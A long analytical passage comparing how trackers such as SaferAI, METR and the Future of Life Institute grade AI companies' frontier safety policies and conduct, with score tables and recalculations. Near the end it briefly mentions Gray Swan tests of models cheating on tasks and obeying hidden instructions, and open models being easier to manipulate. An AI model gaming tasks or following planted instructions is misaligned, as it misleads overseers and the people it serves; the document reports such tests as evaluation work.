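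| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | No update listed | Published (December 2025) |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No update listed | Published (December 2025) |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | No update listed | Published (December 2025) |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No update listed | Published (December 2025) |
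| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No update listed | Published (December 2025) |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | No update listed | Published (December 2025) |
| Nvidia* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February or March 2025 | No update listed | Published, probably late (December 2025) |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | By March 2025 | No update listed | Disputed (December 2025) |
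| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | No update listed | Disputed (December 2025) |
| Mistral AI | None | – | – | No policy (June 2026) |
| Z.ai | None | – | – | No policy (June 2026) |
| Inflection AI | None | – | – | No policy (December 2025) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – | No policy (December 2025) |
| MiniMax* | None | – | – | No policy (December 2025) |
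| 01.AI* | None | – | – | No policy (December 2025) |

\* Joined in February 2025.

Some companies met the deadline without having to write anything new. Anthropic's policy was already eight months old when the company signed at Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also count twelve companies and say their policies followed the Seoul summit. Most did, but the pledge can't have caused Anthropic's.

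Nvidia probably missed the deadline. The early copy of METR's list already includes xAI's draft but still has Nvidia among the companies without a policy. Nvidia had joined only days before the deadline, so it's hard to draw conclusions from a delay of a few weeks. MiniMax and 01.AI joined at the same time, which could also explain a short delay, but METR's list still had no policy from either company ten months later.

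Most of the companies that had not published a policy around the time of the deadline still had not done so ten months later. Leaving aside IBM and Samsung, the early copy of the list showed seven signatories without a policy. In December 2025, METR still listed all of them except Nvidia as having none.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has newer evidence on two of the six. Its indicator for the Seoul commitments, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, records that Mistral and Z.ai had signed but not published a safety policy. The institute treats both as leading AI companies, which makes it harder for them to argue that the pledge was meant for others. The index doesn't cover Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax or 01.AI, and any of these may have published a policy since December 2025.

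The same indicator is good evidence that a company's policy exists, but its ratings of implementation are weak evidence of what the company has done with that policy. The Future of Life Institute describes the policies of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. But Anthropic's rating comes from its own answer to the institute's survey, and xAI did not return the survey.

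DeepSeek and Alibaba appear there as non-signatories. Neither has published a safety policy. Z.ai has not published one either, although it promised to.

Z.ai's reliance on the state is the closest thing to an explanation for why it has no policy. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba for deferring entirely to government guidance. The main binding rule the institute cites requires providers to remove unlawful content, retrain their models and report incidents. It isn't aimed at catastrophic risks, so complying with it would not replace the missing policy, even though a company could reasonably prefer binding law to a voluntary document.

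Z.ai's leadership has nonetheless shown concern about extreme risks. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. According to the Future of Life Institute, nobody in the leadership of the other eight companies signed it. The institute also says that Mistral's leadership consistently downplays the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismisses them.

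When it released its tracker, The Midas Project argued in the Journal of Cyber Policy that governments, as well as civil society, had to stop companies from improving their reputations with promises they didn't keep. The British government was well placed to do this because it had announced the pledge and kept the list of signatories. But the last update it lists on its page for the commitments, which added the late signatories, came before the deadline. Even the ITU cited The Midas Project's tracker on which companies had complied.

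## Grading what the safety policies say

Cohere and Anthropic have both published safety policies, but Anthropic commits to far more in its policy. To measure that difference, a tracker has to judge how firmly each clause binds the company. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI have done this in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a newer version of the study mentioned above, explains their method and scores all twelve published policies.

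### What SaferAI looks for

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have decades of practice in managing risks that can kill people. SaferAI adapted their standards into a rubric of 65 indicators for AI companies (it calls them criteria). The rubric has four parts, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification is about how a company decides what to worry about. It should cover the dangers that experts write about and explain any it leaves out (40% of this part), search for dangers that nobody has listed yet (20%), and work out step by step how each danger could lead to harm (40%).
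- Risk analysis and evaluation is about limits. The company should state the most risk it is willing to accept, known as its risk tolerance (35%). It should turn this into thresholds, and stop if it can't meet them (65%).
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves (50%) and regular testing of both the models and the safeguards (50%).
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions (25%), who advises and challenges them (20%), audits (20%), oversight by the board or another body (20%), staff culture (10%) and openness to outsiders (5%).

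On limits, SaferAI ideally wants a company to give its risk tolerance as a number, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The company would then set thresholds in pairs, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguard has to work. In the invented hospital example, three break-ins out of ten is a threshold of the first kind. An example of the second is that fewer than 1% of attempts get past a filter. The company should also show that the two thresholds together keep the risk within its tolerance.

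For each indicator, the scorers choose one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% for decent detail with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish nothing from almost nothing. Scorers give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". On some indicators, a company can also score well by having outsiders verify its safeguards, even if it describes them only briefly.

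The definitions of the higher scores are misleading. A score of 100% is defined as "implementation is exemplary", but the scorers read only the policies and can't see what a company has implemented. To get full marks, a company would actually need an exemplary written commitment. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) repeated the misleading definition, explaining 100% as exemplary implementation.

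In its first rating system, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI graded companies out of five based on their system cards and research papers as well as their policies. It later stopped counting the system cards and papers because large companies publish more of them and because a paper may describe something a company tried only once. The change makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it also means that a difference between a 2024 grade and a later score is not reliable evidence of progress or decline.

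### The scores

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
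| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all companies combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

These scores describe the policies as they stood around the end of 2025. The Anthropic policy scored here is version 2.2, from May 2025, and METR lists five later versions in its index. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the table does not show the current standings.

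The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard. They accept that a young industry will fall short of what aviation built up over decades. For a more realistic comparison, they calculated that a company matching the highest score any company got on each indicator would score 54% overall, three times the median.

The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could adopt without inventing anything. In analysis and evaluation, even the combined best is only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for setting and measuring a tolerable level of AI risk may not exist yet.

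All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference, and on whether they stated a risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. OpenAI and xAI defined severe harm but didn't give the probability they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people, or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's thresholds were more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

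SaferAI checks whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. OpenAI and xAI therefore both got 50% for describing a tolerance in words, although xAI's limit is much stricter. A company can also score well for a capability threshold set too high to ever matter, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

### Scoring one threshold

Several companies worry about models that speed up AI research, because progress could then become too fast for people to supervise. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, sets one threshold at a model capable of "substantially accelerating" such research "from historical rates".

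One of SaferAI's indicators is whether a company defines its capability thresholds in numbers. To score highly, a company needs at least one numerical threshold for each danger and must be able to measure the model against that threshold before release. A company that names a measurable test but sets no threshold score gets partial credit.

Google DeepMind's wording contains no number. "Substantially" could mean 20% faster or ten times faster, and "historical rates" could refer to any period. On its own, the sentence deserves a score of 0%, or 10% at most. SaferAI gave the whole policy 10% on this indicator.

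The previous version of the same policy was worded better, giving a factor of two as an example and naming 2020–2024 as the period to compare with. OpenAI's threshold for the same danger is more precise still. A model reaches it by helping to produce an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, provided OpenAI can keep up that pace for several months. People could still argue about which improvements are equally large. OpenAI scored 25% on the indicator because it has few numbers for other dangers, and no company scored higher.

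Here is an invented threshold that would score higher: "Before each release, forty researchers attempt the same ten projects, twenty with the new model and twenty without it. If the group with the model needs half the time or less, the model has crossed the threshold." It includes a number, a comparison and a time for the test, and it leaves the company little to decide later except which projects to use. It would probably earn 75% or more for this danger. The test would also be expensive, which may be why no company has written a threshold like this.

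The reward for such precision is small. This indicator makes up about 2.2% of the total. If Google DeepMind wrote equally good thresholds for every danger and rose from 10% to 75% on it, its overall score would go up by about 1.4 points. (This figure and the other calculations from SaferAI's weights below are not in the study.)

### What the totals hide

The promise to stop when safeguards fall short, which made headlines at Seoul, counts for 3.25% of SaferAI's total, less than the 5% for explaining why a policy leaves out certain dangers. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. If SaferAI cut Anthropic's score for that promise from 50% to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.6 points, from 34% to 33%. That would put it just behind OpenAI, because the two were almost level, but its lead over the other companies would barely change.

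The scores for this promise are also debatable. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI 50%, the highest score awarded. Meta clearly committed to stop development if its safeguards failed, but xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". By SaferAI's own rule about "may" and "will", xAI should have scored lower than Meta.

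Google DeepMind got 10% for the same promise. METR's December 2025 comparison came close to the opposite result, finding conditions for halting development in Google DeepMind's policy and none in xAI's. The results differ partly because METR treats development and deployment separately, while SaferAI also gives credit for a promise to stop deployment. METR also records whether a passage exists, while SaferAI grades how firm it is. A reader who saw only one of the two assessments would misjudge how much the experts agree.

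At SaferAI, one researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. Unlike Wang and colleagues, SaferAI did not have two people score each indicator independently, so there is no agreement rate for the 780 scores. Stelling and colleagues did publish more than 100,000 words of reasons, so a company or critic can contest any single score.

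A one-step change in a single score could reverse Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Raising OpenAI's score for explaining the dangers it leaves out from 50% to 75% would add 1.25 points to its total and put it first. A few disputed scores could not close the much larger gap between those two companies and Cohere.

The published results also contain a small arithmetic error. For measures against models that act harmfully on their own, the table lists weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, but the results match weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%. The error lowers each company's overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

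### Letter grades, a scorecard and plain quotations

Grading safety policies was a new idea in September 2024, when Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to do it in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper for GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. By their count, only four companies had published a policy, and they knew of just one earlier set of criteria. Their rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them concrete, and uses grades from A to F. Letters are less precise than SaferAI's percentages, but that can be an advantage, because few people would try to rank two policies that both got a B, whereas 34% and 33% look like first and second place.

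For AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman instead listed actions that would make AI safer and looked for public information on whether companies were taking them. He grouped the actions into categories and weighted the actions and categories by how important he thought they were at the time. In one category, companies should prepare to protect their model weights and code even from the most capable state-level hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. The best of the seven companies scored 5% there, and five scored zero. The scores date from before he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

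A policy is only one piece of evidence in a scorecard like this, so the results can differ sharply from SaferAI's. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tracker counts. Meta describes in its policy how an attacker could use a model to cause each kind of catastrophe, and is more explicit than Google DeepMind about watching for problems after release. Google DeepMind hedges more in its policy but gets credit elsewhere for its safety research and system cards. A company writing a policy would therefore need a different ranking from someone deciding which company to trust.

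Stein-Perlman had doubts about his own percentages. Announcing the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. A reader commented that it was silly to base a score on guesswork, and reasonably asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI does define each step on its scale in writing, but not the total, which averages very different things.

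METR avoids the problem by not giving scores. In the first edition of *Common Elements*, from August 2024, METR grouped passages from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under shared headings. METR also notes that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk.

On the timing of tests, one of the nine elements, Naver committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. SaferAI gave it 90% for that, even though Naver's policy as a whole got 10%. A reader learns more from the quoted commitment than from either percentage, and can disagree with METR's choice of heading without having to work through a weighted average. But comparing policies this way takes longer, because somebody who wants to know which of twelve is strongest has to read more than a hundred passages and then do the grading alone.

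### Good drafting and good conduct

The main objection to this grading is that it rewards companies for writing well. SaferAI would give a higher score to a company that wrote a long, precise policy and ignored it than to one that kept every promise in a short policy.

SaferAI's own results illustrate this worry. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 could have ranked high without favouritism, because a company that takes advice from the people who wrote the rubric will tend to include what the rubric rewards. Its rank is therefore weak evidence that it is more careful than Google DeepMind.

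On 16 of the 65 indicators, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leading developers. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the other companies, or that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A promise to stop at a threshold constrains a company very little while its models are far from reaching it.

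GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* discusses the promise that Anthropic dropped and concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. If Anthropic would never have paused while its competitors kept going, then SaferAI's 50% gave it credit for a sentence that misled people. Removing the sentence would then lower the score but leave the public better informed.

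The reply is that nobody can check a vague promise. If Google DeepMind released a model that doubled the speed of AI research, it could say this was not "substantial", and no outsider could prove otherwise. If the policy gave a number instead, the same release would be a clear breach. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, critics could point to a broken commitment only because xAI had promised in its policy to share test results.

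This reply is the stronger argument. It justifies giving credit for precise wording, but not concluding that a company SaferAI scores at 34% is safer than one it scores at 20%. A low score is more informative, because a company that hasn't written down a threshold, a safeguard or a person in charge has given outsiders almost nothing to check.

A safety policy can also be both honest and precise. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicate in their policies that they consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. SaferAI discourages this, and Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standards will lead the rest to lower theirs. That danger is real, but a company that intends to keep going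 if its rivals do could still state exactly which rival models would release it from its promise and which safeguards it would keep regardless. Outsiders could check such a clause, and they would learn more from it than from an unconditional promise the company doesn't mean.

Companies have a growing reason to avoid policy statements that could be proved false. Under California's SB 53, a company can be liable for breaking the commitments in its own published policy, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A lawyer might well advise cutting every such statement. Public grades create the opposite incentive, because a company that follows this advice loses points.

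## The AI Safety Index and its panel of experts

SaferAI grades only what companies write in their safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives those policies a sixth of the weight. The rest goes to what companies do, as far as outsiders can tell, including which tests they run, what harm their products cause and how they treat employees who raise concerns. The institute has outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades instead of adding up points. A panel can consider things not anticipated in a rubric, but it is harder for readers to check how it reached a grade.

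The latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026. The institute aims for two editions a year, but no newer one had appeared by early December.

### From evidence to a grade

To choose the companies, the institute started with the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. This regional rule probably helped Mistral enter the index for the first time. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although none of DeepSeek's models was among the ten most capable at the time.

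The nine companies face 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests of the current flagship model for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms (9) covers scores on public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) follows the four parts of SaferAI's rubric.
- Existential safety (4) is about plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
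- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers what the company publishes about its models and incidents, which voluntary schemes it has joined, and its stance on regulation.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. xAI's newest safety policy took effect almost four weeks later, so it probably didn't influence xAI's grade. Most of the evidence is public. It includes investigative journalism, which Wang and colleagues left out when they scored the White House pledge. The lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' suicides therefore count toward the companies' grades.

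Staff also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing policies, and two are about outside testers' ties to the company, such as payments. Five of the nine companies answered, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, took it as a good sign that more than half had replied, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the previous edition, which covered eight companies, also received five replies, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

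Seven experts then graded the evidence. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are academics who work on AI. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert graded only the domains in their own field and gave every company one letter grade per domain. They judged companies against an absolute standard, so in principle all nine could get an A.

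The experts don't score the 37 indicators one by one, and the indicators have no fixed weights. One expert may let a single scandal decide the grade for current harms, while another relies mostly on benchmarks. This freedom had an odd result for the new indicator on military use. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships. But the experts explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". (Anthropic still got the best grade in that domain.)

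The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall score. Each domain counts equally, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
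| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
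| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### Why the letters and the scores don't match

Each letter stands for a number. B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3 and C is 2.0, and the scale continues in the same way down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anyone can therefore try to recalculate the overall scores from the table. For Anthropic:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

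The published score is 2.66. OpenAI's letter grades average 2.10, and its published score is 2.28. All nine companies have a published score above the average of their letter grades, by between 0.06 points (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 points (Z.ai).

The institute probably rounds down, so a domain average of 2.69 would become a C+ even though it is only 0.01 short of a B-. This rule is inferred from the published numbers, but all the overall grades in the table follow it, including xAI's F for a score of 0.65, which is much closer to a D- than to zero. All nine overall scores also fall within the range that rounding down would allow.

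Rounding down makes some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. In one passage of the full report, the Future of Life Institute still gives OpenAI a C+ for 2.28, which contradicts its own table. No company did better than a C+, but Anthropic missed a B- by only 0.04 points.

It also hides some real differences. An F covers everything from 0 up to 0.7, about twice the range of any other letter here. Mistral got an F in five domains, but its overall score is too high for all five to be zero, so at least one expert must have graded it above an F in one of them. Ranking by letters alone would put Alibaba above Z.ai, but Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher.

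### What the confidential grades would show

A gap of 0.01 is meaningless. Whether a larger gap is meaningful depends on how much the experts disagreed, which outsiders can't tell because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Suppose five experts broadly agree about a company's governance and give it a B, a B-, two C+ grades and a C. The average is 2.46, a C+. If they instead gave it an A-, a B+, a C+, a C- and a D+, the average would be the same and readers would see the same C+, but the experts would disagree so much that the grade would depend on who was on the panel.

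The experts seem to have disagreed at times. The Future of Life Institute reports that, on governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others counted it in these companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F, but readers can't see whether all the experts agreed on that grade.

Confidentiality may help experts grade powerful companies frankly. The institute could keep that benefit and still publish the grades without names, or just the highest and lowest grade in each domain. It publishes all the evidence it gave the panel, along with the survey answers, so readers can at least judge for themselves what a company deserves.

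### Four editions

The institute lists four editions, from November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. In the first, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+ and Google DeepMind had a C. Since then, the scores of these three companies have barely changed, while most of the other companies' scores have fallen.

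| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

At least three things could have contributed to these changes. A company may have behaved differently. The institute also added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on serious incidents and military use, and added Trager to the panel, which otherwise stayed largely the same.

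The risk-assessment domain kept the same six indicators, but six of the eight companies got a lower grade in it than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+. Their testing may have gotten worse, the experts may now expect more because the models have become more dangerous, or a different mix of people may have graded the domain. With each expert's grades, a reader could check whether those who served on both panels had lowered their own marks.

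Anthropic's steady total is also misleading because its letter grade changed in all six domains. It went down for risk assessment and information sharing and up for the other four. The grade for its safety policy rose from a C+ to a B-, although an expert on the panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also credited the policy with detailed definitions and outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which presumably outweighed the retreat. A reader who cares mostly about the pause pledge would have graded the policy differently.

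### Silence and bad practice

The institute has to take official reports as true, and it admits that it can't easily tell a company that discloses little about its safety work from one that does little. It tried to choose indicators where the public evidence shows real differences between companies, which only partly solves the problem.

Meta got a D+ for governance, although the experts criticised it for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that stops someone from criticising the company). Z.ai had no reported incidents but got an F because it has no public whistleblowing policy and no clear governance structure. Z.ai may treat its staff worse than Meta does, but we can't tell from this evidence because journalists and courts have looked at Meta far more closely.

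Candour can also expose a company to criticism. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests relate to its internal use of its models. OpenAI said that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute now advises OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use. That is good advice, but other companies may also be using models widely before outside testing is complete, and avoiding criticism by not disclosing it.

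The current-harms grades have a different weakness, which is that they rely heavily on benchmarks. The institute calls benchmark results a floor and says the domain probably understates harm. It says it can't yet measure some harms well, such as damage to education and the concentration of power.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last and disputed the result. It told Axios in a statement that the index penalises its approach of publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on their power.

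Tegmark replied, in an AFP report carried by NDTV, that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without an answer. This is a fair point about Mistral's low grade for information sharing, but it doesn't address whether the indicators suit open models.

He and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, came closer to an answer in an interview with Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. They pointed out that xAI, an American company with closed models, scored about as badly as DeepSeek, which publishes open ones. Z.ai and Alibaba are a better example from the table, since they also publish open models and both scored higher than xAI. Tegmark declined to speculate on whether the top three did well because they are American or because they are rich and have been working on AI the longest.

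Mistral is right about at least one indicator, which measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that lets people download its models can hardly prevent that. But most of the indicators apply equally to an open model. Mistral could publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Testing matters even more for an open model, because the company can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

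The argument about customers adding their own controls works for honest customers, but an attacker will leave the controls out. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, accounts for such attackers in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, running open models without added safety filters and closed models through the developer's own service. This is the right test of what a malicious user can get, but it is a weaker measure of the safety of a well-protected product that a business builds on a Mistral model.

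Well-meaning customers may also rely on a model's default behavior. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in which the start-up Gray Swan compares how models behave in tests. Open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, said that businesses hosting an open model themselves want to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

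### The institute's own views

The Future of Life Institute is also an advocacy group. Axios notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts on its panel share that concern. The institute's newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), announced the index alongside news about AI laws and the results of its own "Keep the Future Human" contest. When the index's Summer 2026 edition came out, Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", and Krueger, who had just graded these companies, called their lack of progress "scandalous".

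The panelists' strong views probably lower the grades. The best company gets a C+ partly because of how much these seven people think a company should be doing, and a panel that considered a catastrophe unlikely might have given the same evidence a B+. That doesn't make the grades wrong. People who have studied a danger for years often worry about it more than others do, and a panel of experts with no opinion on AI risk would be hard to find.

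The order of the companies should be less sensitive, since a harsh grader is harsh on everyone. There are exceptions, though. Four of the ten indicators for information sharing reward a company for cooperating or agreeing with the institute more than for making its models safe:

- answering the institute's survey;
- endorsing the October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence;
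- having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks;
- engaging with AI safety laws, where the experts credited Anthropic for its generally positive stance and faulted OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a more hostile one.

The last two are defensible, because a company that lobbies against safety rules or denies the danger shows the public something about its priorities. The second is harder to justify, because a company could reasonably reject a ban on superintelligence and still take great care with the models it builds.

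The effect of these indicators is probably small. If an expert gave all ten indicators equal weight, the four together would make up a fifteenth of the overall score. The difference between failing all of them and getting full marks would then be 0.29 points. Adding that to Mistral's score would lift it above DeepSeek but leave it below Alibaba. It could easily decide a close contest, however. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither, and Z.ai is ahead by 0.01. (Experts who gave these indicators more weight would increase the effect.)

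The institute has some safeguards against its own bias. Its staff don't grade, and it says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. It used the same search methods for every company and gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American habits of disclosure. It also invites corrections. But it still picks the experts and the indicators. Having a second panel with different views on AI risk grade the same evidence would be the best test of how much that matters.

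### How the rankings compare

Another way to test the index is to see whether other trackers rank the companies in the same order. One such tracker is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score how much companies disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports its 2025 results.

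The table below covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which appear in several of the rankings.

| Tracker | What it grades | Order of the five companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Policies and conduct | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Policies and conduct | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta |
| SaferAI, around the end of 2025 | Written policies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI |
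| Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Public evidence on the White House pledge | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta (xAI did not sign) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure about models | xAI last, the other four in the middle of the full ranking |
| Gray Swan, test for cheating on tasks | Behaviour of models | OpenAI first, Anthropic close behind, xAI and Google DeepMind far behind |
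| Gray Swan, test for hidden instructions | Behaviour of models | Google DeepMind first, Anthropic close behind |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every ranking of policies and public evidence, although the index and SaferAI's ratings use some of the same evidence. Which of the two ranks first is less certain than their lead over the other companies. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one point on the White House pledge, which has no commitment on company structure or whistleblowers. In the Summer 2026 index, Anthropic's largest lead over OpenAI is in governance, where Anthropic received a B and OpenAI a C.

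The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind has a clearer cause, which is that the index covers things SaferAI doesn't look at. The two companies are close on safety policies in both sets of ratings, and the index gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Across all six domains, Google DeepMind's grades add up to 5.4 points more than Meta's, and only 0.3 of those points come from safety policies. Most of the lead comes from information sharing, current harms, risk assessment and existential safety. For example, the index marks Meta down for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

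A ranking based only on disclosure can look completely different. According to Exame, IBM led the Foundation Model Transparency Index by a wide margin with 95 points out of 100, while xAI got 14. Yet METR doesn't count IBM's document as a safety policy. The two results are compatible because a company can be very open about its training data without saying when it would hold a model back.

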